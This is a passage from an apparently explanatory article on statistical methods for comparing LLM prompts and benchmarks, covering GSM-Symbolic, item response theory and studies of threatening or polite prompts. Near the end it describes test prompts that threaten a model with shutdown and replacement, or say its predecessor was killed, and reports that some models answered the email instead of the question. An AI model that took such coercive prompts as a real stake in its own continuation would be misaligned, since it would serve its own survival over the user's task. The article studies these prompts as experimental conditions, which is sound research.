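| Mathstral 7B | 6.9 | 0.47 (0.042) | 0.49 (0.046) |

### Adjusting for number size

For the last column, Długosz and colleagues added a measure of number size to the regression. They took the base-10 logarithm of every whole number written in digits in a question and added up the results, so each extra digit adds about 1. The original bouncy-ball question scores 5.1 and the variant above scores 7.4. For phi-2, each extra point multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.76, so the larger numbers in that variant would cut the odds nearly in half.

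Adjusting for number size made the drop non-significant in four of the eight models. That count overstates the importance of number size, because a p-value can cross 0.05 when the estimate has hardly moved. Among those four models, number size explains about half of the drop on the log-odds scale for Phi-3.5-mini, 40% for Mistral 7B Instruct, and only about a fifth for Gemma 7B Instruct and Gemma 2B. It also explains about a fifth for phi-2, whose drop was large enough to stay significant, and almost nothing for Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Mathstral 7B.

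Długosz and colleagues also used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the numbers in the original questions directly with those in the variants. The test statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, was 0.12. This means that for some cut-off, the share of numbers at or below it differs by 12 percentage points between the two sets. The reported p-value is below 0.001, but the test assumes that all the numbers are independent. They aren't, because the 50 variants of each template draw their numbers from the same ranges, and the numbers within a question are related. If each of the 100 originals counted as only one independent number, the same statistic would give a p-value of about 0.1.

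Nobody disputes the direction of the shift, so the weak p-value matters less. Mirzadeh and colleagues say they had to widen the ranges slightly to get enough variants from each template. They also say the variants have more three-digit answers, but they don't think the increase was large enough to matter.

Whether number size is a confounder depends on the claim being tested. Mirzadeh and colleagues wanted to test logic rather than arithmetic, so for their purpose larger numbers are a flaw in the variants. But larger numbers are also rarer in training data, so a model that relies on familiar patterns should do worse on them too. Adjusting for number size could then remove part of the effect the variants were meant to reveal. Variants whose new numbers have as many digits as the originals would avoid much of this problem.

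### Letting Python do the arithmetic

Długosz and colleagues also tried to take arithmetic out of the task. They rewrote the original prompt's eight worked examples in four ways and retested the eight models. Two versions used ordinary language, one of them with headings for the given quantities and the goal. The other two asked the model to write a short Python function, which a computer then ran to get the answer.

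The next table averages their results over the eight models. Negative numbers mean lower accuracy on the variants, in percentage points.

| Worked examples | All eight models | Without phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −9.2 | −7.7 |
| Reworded | −4.0 | −3.5 |
| Reworded, with headings | −3.2 | −1.3 |
| Code | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| Code, with headings | −1.3 | −1.2 |

For five of the eight models, the drop wasn't significant with any of the four new prompts. The drops shrank partly because of regression to the mean, since Długosz and colleagues picked these models for their large drops with the original prompt. The comparison between rewording and code is fairer because the selection affects both. It suggests arithmetic matters, but much of the contrast comes from phi-2.

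The evidence is good for phi-2 itself. Asking for code raised its accuracy on the variants from 39.7% to 66.6%, but on the originals only from 60% to 63%. Its drop in accuracy from the originals to the variants remained significant with both reworded prompts. The most natural explanation is that phi-2 could usually work out the steps but made mistakes with larger numbers.

Two other models still showed a significant drop in accuracy with one new prompt each. Gemma 2B fell by 10.1 points with the reworded examples, but it did not fall significantly when headings listed what each number referred to. Phi-3.5-mini fell by 4.4 points with the plain code prompt, and its p-value of 0.0495 was just under the 0.05 threshold for significance.

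Długosz and colleagues think Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B relied on patterns learned in training, because their drops in accuracy on the variants remained after the adjustment for number size but disappeared with every new prompt. This is consistent with the models having memorized the original questions, but also with regression to the mean. Llama 3 8B's results are harder to interpret. It often gave no answer to the reworded prompts, and its accuracy on the originals fell from 55% to 21% and 16%, which left little room for a further drop on the variants.

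### Is there a drop that all the models share?

The twelve models with non-significant results may still have had a drop. Eleven of them scored lower on the variants, and the average change across the twelve was −2.7 points. Each test was weak because it relied on only 100 answers to original questions. For example, Mistral 7B v0.1's accuracy fell by 5 points with a p-value of 0.19. That implies a standard error of roughly 4 points, so the test could reliably detect only drops of about 11 points or more.

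A drop in 19 of 20 models would be overwhelming evidence if the models were independent, but many are versions of one another, and all of them answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions had easy numbers, every model would tend to do worse on the variants. Ivanova and colleagues tested for a shared drop in two sets of seven less closely related models and got p-values of 0.047 and 0.078. Their test treats the models as the sample, so it doesn't account for the effect of the particular questions the models shared. A better test would average each template's drop over all the models and then bootstrap the templates, or fit one regression to all the models with random effects for both models and templates.

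Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, fitted a similar joint regression to newer open models, including Qwen 3.5, Olmo 3 and Gemma 3. They corrected errors in the 100 templates, translated them into 15 languages and generated 20 variants of each. Across 705 combinations of model and language, accuracy was 3.1 points lower on the variants, and the odds ratio from the joint regression was 0.74 (p < 0.001). So there seems to be a shared drop, and it isn't limited to the models of 2024, although all 705 combinations use the same 100 problems.

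The drop was smallest in English, at 1.7 points (95% interval −0.6 to 4.0), and largest in Russian, at 5.5 points (4.6 to 6.5). If the drop came mainly from models having memorized GSM8K's published English text, it should have been largest in English. The templates are derived from the original ones, so larger numbers may still explain part of the drop.

### What the original authors replied

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues respond to the critique by Ivanova and colleagues. They accept that the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. Ivanova and colleagues treat each answer as a random event with some probability of being right. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that someone who truly understands a school problem will solve it every time, whatever names it uses. By that standard, a solver fails if its result changes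 when the names change, even if average accuracy doesn't fall.

They back this up with variants that change only the names, so larger numbers can't be the cause. Gemma 2 9B got some of these wrong even when it had solved the original question. The models always output the most likely next word, so random sampling can't explain the changes either.

This argument is better than the one from average accuracy, but it shows only that irrelevant details affect some models' answers. A solver that reasons correctly but carelessly would also get some variants wrong, and the reply rules out this explanation only by assuming that people almost never slip on problems this easy. The names-only variants don't settle whether models memorized the answers either. They keep the original numbers and therefore the original answer, so a model that had memorized it could still give it.

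### Larger models and irrelevant details

Długosz and colleagues tested only older models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). Their results therefore provide little evidence about the most capable models, for which the original drop was already small.

The largest drops in the original study came from a different change, adding a detail that seemed relevant but wasn't, such as a remark that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1%. Ivanova and colleagues found this kind of drop significant for every model, so the dispute here is over how to interpret it.

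*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a rerun with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues hadn't released the questions with added details, so the rerun used 945 new ones written by Claude Opus 4.6. Accuracy dropped by about as much as before. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each added detail was irrelevant, and kept only 117 questions. One rejected detail was that bags "used to contain" a different weight last season, which a reasonable reader might take into account. On the 117 questions, the drops were between 0 and 2 points, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

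The added details often changed the apparent meaning of the question, so a different answer wasn't necessarily a failure of reasoning. A model did the filtering, which is a weakness because it may have removed details that confuse models along with those that are truly ambiguous. When Opus did the filtering instead, it kept about three times as many questions, and the drops in accuracy were still indistinguishable from zero.

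## How can prompts be compared when the questions must differ?

The reanalysis of GSM-Symbolic could match every variant to an original question. Some prompt experiments give each question only one prompt, so they have no pairs to match.

The questions must differ when a company tests prompts on live users. If it tries a new prompt on its support assistant, it sends each customer one reply and can observe only whether that reply solved the problem. It can later rerun the logged request with the old prompt and grade the result, but it won't learn how the customer would have reacted. The questions may also have to differ when they come from a secret exam. A provider that receives a question could train a later model on it, so the exam's owner may retire each question after a single use.

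Reusing the same questions is possible with long tasks, but it takes a lot of computation. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) describes a benchmark of 820 problems from the company Meta. Testing one model at one setting, with five attempts per problem, took about 56 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Someone who compares published results also can't choose which questions the original researchers used.

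### Random allocation and difficulty bands

If the questions must differ, each one should be randomly assigned to a prompt. The estimated effect is then unbiased, though noisier than in a paired design. In the running example, with success probabilities of 90% and 30%, 50 questions per prompt give a standard error of 9.8 points, against 7.7 with pairing. Using 80 questions per prompt would make up the difference. So giving up pairing is a fairly small disadvantage when questions are plentiful and each gets a single answer anyway, as with live traffic. If one customer can send several requests, the company should assign prompts by customer and cluster the standard error by customer.

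A researcher who knows roughly how hard the questions are can do better by sorting them into difficulty bands and splitting each band at random between the prompts. In the running example, each prompt would get exactly 25 easy and 25 hard questions. The two sets would then be equally hard, so the standard error would be 7.7 points, the same as with pairing.

Real bands contain questions of unequal difficulty, so they remove only part of the question variance. If the bands explain a share $r$ of it, and the model answers each of $n$ questions per prompt $R$ times, the standard error is

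$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\left[0.09\,(1-r) + \frac{0.15}{R}\right]}$$

With 50 questions per prompt, this gives the following standard errors, in percentage points.

| Share of question variance explained | One run per question | Ten runs per question |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.8 | 6.5 |
| 13% | 9.6 | 6.1 |
| 50% | 8.8 | 4.9 |
| 90% | 8.0 | 3.1 |
| 100% | 7.7 | 2.4 |

Good bands matter most when the researcher plans repeated runs. The researcher also has to use the bands in the analysis, by calculating the accuracy gap within each band and averaging the gaps. A standard error that ignores the bands will be too large. When requests arrive one at a time, the researcher can prepare a shuffled list for each band, with equal numbers of both prompts, and follow it in order.

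We can also use bands to correct a comparison after the test has been run. In the earlier example, the baseline prompt scored 66% on 30 easy and 20 hard questions, and the threat prompt scored 54% on 20 easy and 30 hard ones. Both prompts got 90% of the easy questions right (27 of 30 and 18 of 20) and 30% of the hard ones (6 of 20 and 9 of 30). If we give the bands equal weight, both prompts score 60%. Readers can do this with published results whenever a paper reports accuracy by band or gives the score on each question.

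### Adjusting for difficulty measured beforehand

Regression adjustment does the same job without dividing the questions into bands. Let $h_i$ be a measure of how easy question *i* is, such as the model's success rate on it in pilot runs with the baseline prompt. The regression predicts each score from the prompt and from $h_i$, and its estimate of the prompt's effect is

$$\text{adjusted gap} = \text{raw gap} - \gamma\,(\bar h_B - \bar h_A)$$

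where $\bar h_A$ and $\bar h_B$ are the averages for the baseline's and the threat's questions, and $\gamma$ is how much a score rises, on average, when $h_i$ rises by one point. If the pilot measured difficulty perfectly, $\gamma$ would be 1, and the adjusted gap in the example would be −12 − (54 − 66) = 0 points.

The pilot has to be separate from the experiment. If the researcher estimated difficulty from the answers given under the threat, any drop in accuracy the threat caused would make those questions look harder, and adjusting for difficulty would remove part of the effect the researcher wanted to measure.

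A noisy pilot removes only part of the difficulty gap. With one pilot run per question, $h_i$ is either 0 or 1, $\gamma$ falls to about 0.37, and the adjusted gap is still −7.6 points. With ten pilot runs, the adjusted gap is −1.8 points. This remaining gap is bias if the two sets of questions came from different sources. If the researcher allocated the questions at random, there is no systematic gap to remove, and a noisy pilot only reduces precision.

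A pilot also measures difficulty under one particular prompt. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) tested how well such measurements carry over to other prompts. They gave 2,365 school science questions from the ARC-Easy benchmark to 15 open models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each model saw every question under 32 prompt configurations, combining four wordings of the instructions, four orders of the answer options, and either zero or two solved examples. The reliability of one configuration is the share of the variation in its results between questions that reflects their average difficulty across configurations. Reliability was at most 0.65 for every model, and 0.04 for two that were close to guessing. A reliability of 0.65 would leave about a third of a difficulty gap in place, or 4 of the 12 points.

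The models in this test always gave the same answer to the same prompt, so random variation between runs can't explain the low reliability. But the wording may not have changed the questions' difficulty much. When a model only slightly favors one option over another, a small change in wording can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

Averaging over configurations helps a lot. If one configuration has reliability $\rho_1$, the average of $K$ has reliability

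$$\rho_K = \frac{K\rho_1}{1+(K-1)\rho_1}$$

so four configurations with a reliability of 0.65 each give 0.88. With all 32, Li and Ni found a reliability of at least 0.85 for every model that did better than chance. A pilot should therefore spread its runs over several wordings instead of repeating one.

Measures of difficulty that take less work are much worse. In NIST's data on GPQA-Diamond, questions that their writers had labelled at three different levels of difficulty had nearly the same median difficulty for the models. Language models' ratings are no more reliable. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) compared such ratings with results from a large reading and writing test. All the models struggled to identify the questions that people found hard, and GPT 5.4 tended to rate questions as easier than they were.

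A question's difficulty is also hard to predict from its text. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) tried to predict how difficult 14,042 questions were for language models. A program that turned each question and its answer options into numbers predicted 13% of the variance in difficulty. The question's subject alone, one of 57, predicted 14%. Bands that explain 13% of the question variance are hardly worth making, as the table of standard errors shows.

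Other models' answers are a better guide to how hard a question is. Paquin and Jain estimated difficulty from the answers of 1,000 open models, and the estimates from two random halves of those models had a correlation of 0.99. However, many of the models are variants of one another, and both halves contained the same families. The correlation shows that the questions' average difficulty for these models is well measured, but a new model may find different questions hard.

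### Putting ability and difficulty on one scale

Examiners have long had to compare people who took different tests, and their main tool is item response theory. It assigns an ability to each test-taker and a difficulty to each question, and uses the two to predict the chance of a correct answer. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) recommends it for AI benchmarks because it separates a benchmark's difficulty from the models' capability.

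The simplest version is the Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

The log-odds of a correct answer are $\theta - b$, where $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability and $b$ is the question's difficulty. A test-taker whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. The chance is 73% if the ability is one unit higher and 27% if it is one unit lower.

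The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, $a$, for each question:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Discrimination is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. If $a$ is 2, the chance rises from 12% when ability is one unit below the question's difficulty to 88% when it is one unit above. If $a$ is 0.5, the chance rises only from 38% to 62%, so the question does little to distinguish strong test-takers from weak ones. A three-parameter version also sets a minimum chance of success, since someone who guesses on a four-option question will be right about a quarter of the time.

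In a prompt experiment, the test-taker is a model together with a prompt. The effect of the threat is the difference between the model's ability with the threat and its ability with the baseline prompt. With the Rasch formula, this difference is the coefficient $\beta_1$ from the random-intercept regression, and a question's difficulty is its intercept with the sign reversed.

The 66% and 54% in the running example imply the same ability. Suppose earlier tests showed that, with the baseline prompt, the model answers 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones correctly.

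1. Set the baseline's ability to 0. The scale has no natural zero, so any number would do.
2. Convert 90% and 30% to log-odds, which gives 2.20 and −0.85. Log-odds equal ability minus difficulty, so easy questions have a difficulty of −2.20 and hard ones 0.85.
3. Write the expected number of correct answers under the threat as a function of its unknown ability:

$$\frac{20}{1+e^{-(\theta+2.20)}} + \frac{30}{1+e^{-(\theta-0.85)}}$$

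4. Find the ability that makes this equal to 27, the number the model got right. At $\theta = 0$ the two terms are 18 and 9.

The expected score always rises with ability, so 0 is the only solution, and the estimated effect of the threat is zero. The next table gives the expected score on each set of questions at several levels of ability.

| Ability | 30 easy, 20 hard | 20 easy, 30 hard |
|---|---|---|
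| −0.5 | 59% | 46% |
| 0 | 66% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 62% |
| 1 | 79% | 71% |

If the model had instead scored 46% with the threat, its ability would have been −0.5. Its expected score on the baseline's questions would then have been 59%, so the threat would have lowered its score on them by 7 points.

The correction removes the bias but not the noise. With one answer to each question, the estimated difference in ability has a standard error of about 0.5, even if the difficulties are known exactly. The 95% margin is about one unit either way, so an estimate of zero is compatible with a large effect in either direction.

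### Linking two sets of questions

That solution required question difficulties measured in advance. Without them, the researcher has only the model's answers to one set of questions under the baseline prompt and to another set under the threat prompt. As *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes, the ability scale has no intrinsic zero or unit, and software typically fixes both by convention. If the software sets the average difficulty of each set to zero, it produces two scales with the same unit but different zeros, like Celsius and Kelvin. The researcher must work out the offset between the scales before subtracting an ability on one from an ability on the other.

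Examiners compare results from different questions when they issue a new version of a test, and call this equating. It relies on anchors, which *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes as questions or people that appear in more than one version of the test.

Suppose each prompt's set includes the same 20 anchor questions, and the model scores 60% on them with both prompts. The threat then seems to have made no difference, and any gap on the remaining questions must come from their difficulty. For a single model, only the anchors, which form a small paired experiment, can separate the prompt's effect from the difficulty of the other questions. Asking each anchor once under each prompt gives a standard error of 12 points, and asking each one ten times under each prompt reduces it to 4. A researcher who can reuse only a few questions should therefore run those few many times.

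Other models can provide the link even when the tested model never sees a question twice. Suppose three other models answer both sets with the baseline prompt, and the researcher fits a separate Rasch model to each set. Ignoring luck, the results might look like this:

| Test-taker | Ability on first set's scale | Ability on second set's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Model P, baseline | 0.48 | −0.13 |
| Model Q, baseline | 1.28 | 0.67 |
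| Model R, baseline | 1.98 | 1.37 |
| Tested model, baseline | 0.98 | – |
| Tested model, threat | – | 0.37 |

The threat had no effect on the tested model's ability. The model's estimated ability is 0.98 on the first scale and 0.37 on the second, but the other three models' estimated abilities are also 0.61 lower on the second scale, although neither they nor their prompt changed. Adding 0.61 to every ability on the second scale brings the tested model back to 0.98.

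The linking models have to answer both sets with the same prompt. If they answered the second set with the threat, their drop would include the threat's effect on them, and the correction would wrongly subtract it. Linking is easier with models than with people because, as *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* points out, a model can answer every question, while examiners can rarely get everyone to do so. A model that runs on the researcher's own computers can also answer secret questions without revealing them to a provider.

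A link is safer when it rests on more anchors. *Rating the Raters* (2026) used only one, an item about sentiment, to compare how people and language models apply a scale for hateful comments. The study shifted all the human difficulties by a constant so that the two groups matched on that item. Any peculiarity in how models judge sentiment would therefore move every other item by the same amount. A larger shared set, like the 80 items that Tang and colleagues gave to 79 models, would make the link depend far less on any one item.

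### Does difficulty stay put when the prompt changes?

Random allocation works however a prompt affects individual questions. Linking and the adjustment of unequal sets both require the questions to keep their relative difficulty when the prompt changes. If a threat in the prompt makes every question harder by the same amount, both methods still work, because the effect is the same as lowering the model's ability. A prompt that affects some questions more than others can bias the comparison.

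Examiners call this differential item functioning. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) defines it as a systematic difference between groups in the chance that people of equal ability answer a question correctly. In a prompt experiment, the prompts take the place of the groups. A broader condition is that the test measures the same thing in every group, which *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) treats as necessary for any valid comparison between groups.

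A small departure from the Rasch model causes only a limited error. Suppose the threat lowers accuracy on hard questions from 30% to 20% and doesn't change accuracy on easy ones. The model would score 48% on the threat's 20 easy and 30 hard questions, which implies an ability of −0.38. The Rasch model would then predict a drop of 5.3 points on the baseline's questions, but the true drop is 4 points.

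A researcher can test a question for differential functioning by fitting a logistic regression that predicts a correct answer from ability and group. A clear group effect means the question favors one group beyond what ability explains. The test needs plenty of data. If a model gets an anchor question right five times out of ten with one prompt and nine times out of ten with the other, the difference isn't significant (p = 0.14 on Fisher's exact test). Small samples can also produce implausible estimates. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* reports a shift of 76.6 in log-odds for one exam question, which is far too large to be real. Logistic regression tends to give such estimates when everyone in one group answers correctly.

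The difficulty of multiple-choice questions can change with their format. ARC, the source of the ARC-Easy questions, also has a harder set called ARC Challenge. Researchers used to test models on both sets by showing a question without its answer options and measuring the probability the model assigned to each option as a continuation. *In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) reports that showing all the options together, as in an ordinary exam, raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on ARC Challenge from 64% to 93%.

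The change helped the Challenge questions more than the Easy ones, and the accuracy gap between the two sets shrank by up to a factor of six. Part of the reason is that some questions hardly make sense without the options. For example, a puppy is the right answer to "Which of these most likely has the greatest mass?" if the alternatives are lizards, but not if they are elephants. Borchmann had GPT-4o classify the questions, and it put 31% of ARC Challenge in this category, compared with 21% of ARC Easy.

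Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Challenge set is 18 points harder than the Easy set in the old format and 3 points harder in the new one. A researcher tests the old format on Easy questions and the new format on Challenge questions, then adjusts for the difference in difficulty measured in a pilot. If the pilot used the old format, the adjusted result is the effect on Challenge questions. If it used the new format, the result is the effect on Easy questions, which is also correct but 15 points smaller.

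The same change complicates comparisons between published results. Meta reported 57.4% on ARC Challenge for Llama 2 70B and 92.9% for Llama 3 70B, a gain of 35.5 points. Borchmann reran both models and concluded that Meta had changed the format between the two reports. When both models were tested in the same format, the gain was 6.8 points without the options and 11.7 with them.

Translation is a harder test because it changes the question itself. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) examined about 100 models on translated versions of a mathematics benchmark and of MMLU. They fitted a Rasch model for each language and aligned its scale with the English one, using as anchors the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. They then tested whether the other questions had shifted in difficulty, and traced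 the instability to particular questions rather than to a change affecting a whole language. On the mathematics benchmark, some questions kept almost the same difficulty rank in every language, while others moved across nearly the whole range. The English and Indic questions compared earlier weren't translations of each other, so they provided no anchors for this method.

Those results also favor the Rasch model over the two-parameter one when a researcher measures questions under one condition and uses the measurements under another. On the mathematics benchmark, the difficulty rankings in two languages had an average correlation of about 0.5, compared with only 0.1 for the discrimination rankings. The two-parameter model fitted the answers within each language better, but much of what it added didn't transfer between languages.

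Paquin and Jain found differential functioning between families of models on MMLU, so a link based on one family may be slightly off for another. They also tested the assumption that a single ability is enough, and found a correlation of 0.965 between ability on science and mathematics questions and ability on the rest, which is close to a single ability but measurably short of it. A prompt can still widen such differences. In Patel and colleagues' tests, letting models reason for longer, at a medium setting instead of a low one, raised their ability by an average of 0.42 units on spatial and intuitive problems but only 0.17 on problems about following constraints. A comparison that used mostly spatial problems for one setting and mostly constraint problems for the other could not summarize the effect in one number.

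### Recent uses with incomplete data

The idea of treating a prompt as the test-taker goes back at least to Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*. They wanted to know how much a model's accuracy varies over 100 or more prompt templates without running every template on every question. Their method, PromptEval, works as follows:

1. Pick a template that has had the fewest questions so far, and give it a new question that has had the fewest templates.
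2. Repeat until the budget runs out, so that the templates get different but overlapping sets of questions.
3. Fit a Rasch model, or an extension that also uses features of the templates' text.
4. Estimate each template's accuracy from its observed scores, plus the predicted success probability on every question it didn't get.

On MMLU, the method could estimate the spread of accuracy over 100 templates from about as many answers as two ordinary runs of the benchmark produce. For the median template, 200 answers, or two per template, were often enough, but the best and worst templates needed more. The method therefore needs fewer answers to describe a population of prompts than to compare two particular ones, since two answers are almost no evidence about any single template.

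Patel and colleagues applied a two-parameter model to 53 test-takers, nearly all of which were a language model at a particular reasoning setting. The effect of changing the setting is the difference in ability between two test-takers. Moving from low to high raised Claude 4.6 Opus's ability by 0.92 units, on a scale where the leaderboard spans about 3. Moving from high to the highest setting raised GPT 5.4 Pro's by only 0.012.

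Their data had gaps because some attempts timed out or came back empty, especially on hard problems with long reasoning. The analysis treats these attempts as missing instead of wrong. At its highest setting, GPT 5.4 failed in this way 2.3% of the time, which pulled its average score below that of the next setting down, although its estimated ability was higher. Treating the failures as missing is right if they came from faulty infrastructure, as the researchers believe. If the model ran out of time because it was making no progress, leaving those attempts out overstates its ability, and item response theory offers no way to distinguish the two cases.

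The same study includes an experiment with a more incomplete design. Each of 246 people, who could use AI tools, received 20 random problems, and the model used the ones they answered to place them on the same scale as the AI systems. The 15 best participants ranked above every AI system working alone. However, the researchers chose those 15 using ability estimates from the same answers, so some of their lead is probably luck.

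Benchmarks that grow over time leave a different kind of gap. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Data* gives the example of LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. Its table of 72 models by 1,055 problems is 88.8% full because the older models were tested on only the first 713 or 880 problems. The early problems can serve as anchors, but newer models may have seen them in training. That would make the anchors easier for the newer models only, and using them to link the results would make the later problems look harder than they are.

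Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, went furthest in reducing what a new test-taker has to do. They first collected complete results for 65 models on 109,564 questions. A new model then answered 16 questions, which an algorithm picked one at a time based on its earlier answers. From those answers, a version of the two-parameter model that includes several abilities predicted the new model's accuracy on 112 tasks it hadn't attempted, with an average error of less than 7 points. Choosing questions that used few tokens as well as being informative cut the tokens needed for that precision from 141,000 to 22,000.

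Savings like these are attractive for expensive agent tasks, but 128 questions only brought the average error below 6 points, which is too large to detect a 5-point prompt effect on a single task. Some of the error might cancel when the same model is tested with two prompts. The study compared models rather than prompts, so it doesn't show how much would cancel.

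## What do same-question experiments find about threats, rewards and politeness?

Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, has said that language models tend to do better when people threaten them. *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), a Wharton School study, tested this idea on five models, using the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro. Each model answered every question 25 times with a baseline prompt and 25 times with each of eight additions to it. The additions included threats to kick a puppy, punch the model or report it to HR, tips of a thousand or a trillion dollars, and the sentence "This is very important to my career!"

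No addition to the prompt reliably improved accuracy across the models. Testing eight additions on five models gave 40 comparisons with the baseline on each set of questions, and about two of every 40 would be significant by chance. Meincke and colleagues found five significant differences on GPQA Diamond and ten on MMLU-Pro, so some of the effects are probably real. But 14 of the 15 involved two Gemini models, and each model's comparisons share a baseline score, so those results aren't independent.

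One of the 15 was the sentence about a career, which changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on GPQA Diamond by 4.0 points (95% interval 1.4 to 6.5, p = 0.002). This was probably a gain. The published figure is −4.0 for "Baseline vs. Important to Career", and in an earlier report the Wharton group subtracted the second prompt's score from the first's. The change wouldn't be significant after a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons, which requires a p-value below 0.00125.

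That interval extends about 2.5 points either way, which suggests a paired analysis. Counting all 4,950 answers per prompt as independent would give at most 2 points, and treating the two prompts' questions as different questions would give roughly 7. The error bars in the Wharton charts each cover one prompt, so readers can't use them to judge the difference between prompts.

### Two additions with larger effects

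One of the eight additions was a fake email from one researcher to another. In it, the sender asked the recipient to submit the question to the model and warned that the model would be shut down and replaced unless it got all 100 trials right. With the email added, Gemini 1.5 Flash did significantly worse on GPQA Diamond, and both Gemini models' scores fell sharply on MMLU-Pro. Meincke and colleagues examined the replies and found that the models were responding to the email instead of answering the question. The lower scores therefore don't show that the threat made the models worse at engineering.

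The largest gain came from a prompt that combines a threat with a reward. It raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on MMLU-Pro by close to 10 points. The prompt opens by telling the model that it is an expert at academic questions, then adds that it "desperately needs money" for its mother's cancer treatment, that its predecessor was killed for not checking its work, and that it will earn a billion dollars for a good job.

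That opening may explain much of the gain. In *Playing Pretend* (2025), Basil, Shapiro and colleagues tested prompts that only assign the model a role, such as a world-class expert in engineering. Five of these expert roles raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on 300 MMLU-Pro questions, and the engineering role raised it by 8.9 points (interval 3.3 to 14.8). None of the other five models improved significantly on those questions. A follow-up could test the story with and without its first sentence.

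The interval for the engineering expert is more than twice as wide as the one for the career sentence, even though it comes from more questions. It is about as wide as an unpaired analysis would give, so a paired analysis of average accuracy might make this gain look more certain. Even so, expert roles seem to help few models. *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability* (Vaugrante et al., 2025) tested several published techniques, including assigning an expert role, on hand-checked questions and found almost no significant differences.

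### Does politeness raise accuracy?

In *Prompting Science Report 1*, the Wharton group (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini every GPQA Diamond question 100 times with each prompt. They counted how many questions each model passed at three pass marks, and tested the differences with a paired bootstrap and permutation method. The table shows the share of questions passed with "I order" minus the share passed with "please", in percentage points.

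| Correct answers needed, out of 100 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | +4.0 (p = 0.065) | −6.6 (p = 0.006) |
| 90 | +3.5 (p = 0.078) | +0.5 (p = 0.81) |
| 100 | 0.0 (p = 1.0) | +1.5 (p = 0.32) |

Only one difference is significant, and it would remain so after a Bonferroni correction for these six tests, but not after one for all 36 prompt comparisons in the report. At the same pass mark, the differences for the two models are also in opposite directions.

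Pass marks discard information about how much the number of right answers changed. At a mark of 51, a question that goes from 50 right answers to 51 counts as a new pass, while one that goes from 55 to 95 counts as no change. A paired t-test on each question's average score would have used all the answers.

More surprisingly, *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) reported that GPT-4o did better with rude prompts. In its experiment with 50 questions and five tones, mentioned earlier, average accuracy over ten runs rose steadily from 80.8% with very polite prompts to 84.8% with very rude ones. A paired t-test for that gap gave a p-value that rounds to zero.

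Their test paired the ten runs instead of the questions, so it supports a claim about only those 50 questions. With 50 questions, a 4-point gain is a net gain of two questions. If exactly two had changed from always wrong to always right, McNemar's exact test would give a p-value of 0.5.

The gap disappeared in a larger experiment by the same researchers. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026) used seven tones and 570 MMLU questions, again with ten runs. This table gives the average accuracy for four of the tones.

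| Model | Neutral | Very polite | Very rude | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 88.5% | 88.2% | 88.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 86.4% | 86.3% | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.1% | 88.5% | 87.7% | 88.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 88.2% | 86.5% | 86.0% | 87.0% |

GPT-4o scored 0.3 points lower with very rude prompts than with very polite ones. The threat raised accuracy by up to 0.9 points in the two OpenAI models and lowered it by up to 1.6 points in the two Gemini models. The threat prompt also included an order to answer instantly, despite a separate instruction to reason step by step, so any effect may come from that order and not the threat.

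Kumar and Dobariya again used the runs as the sample, and found a significant effect of tone on accuracy in three models. They couldn't run this test on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, because its scores were identical in all ten runs. A test that uses the questions as the sample still works for this model. It got 17 more questions right with the neutral prompt, its best, than with the rude one, its worst. Kumar and Dobariya counted 25 questions that it got right with the neutral prompt but wrong with the rude one, so there must be 8 where the reverse happened. The mid-p version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.003. But this pair has the largest gap of the 21 possible pairs of tones, and a Bonferroni correction raises the p-value to 0.06.

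The same pair did test question by question in another paper with the main title *Mind Your Tone* (2026). After Holm's correction, accuracy was significantly lower with a threatening tone than with a neutral one, by 6.7 points in one set of results and 2.1 in another. In the first set, flattery lowered accuracy by more, 10.4 points. The threat results are the best evidence among these studies that a threat can lower accuracy on a fixed set of questions, though they concern particular wordings.

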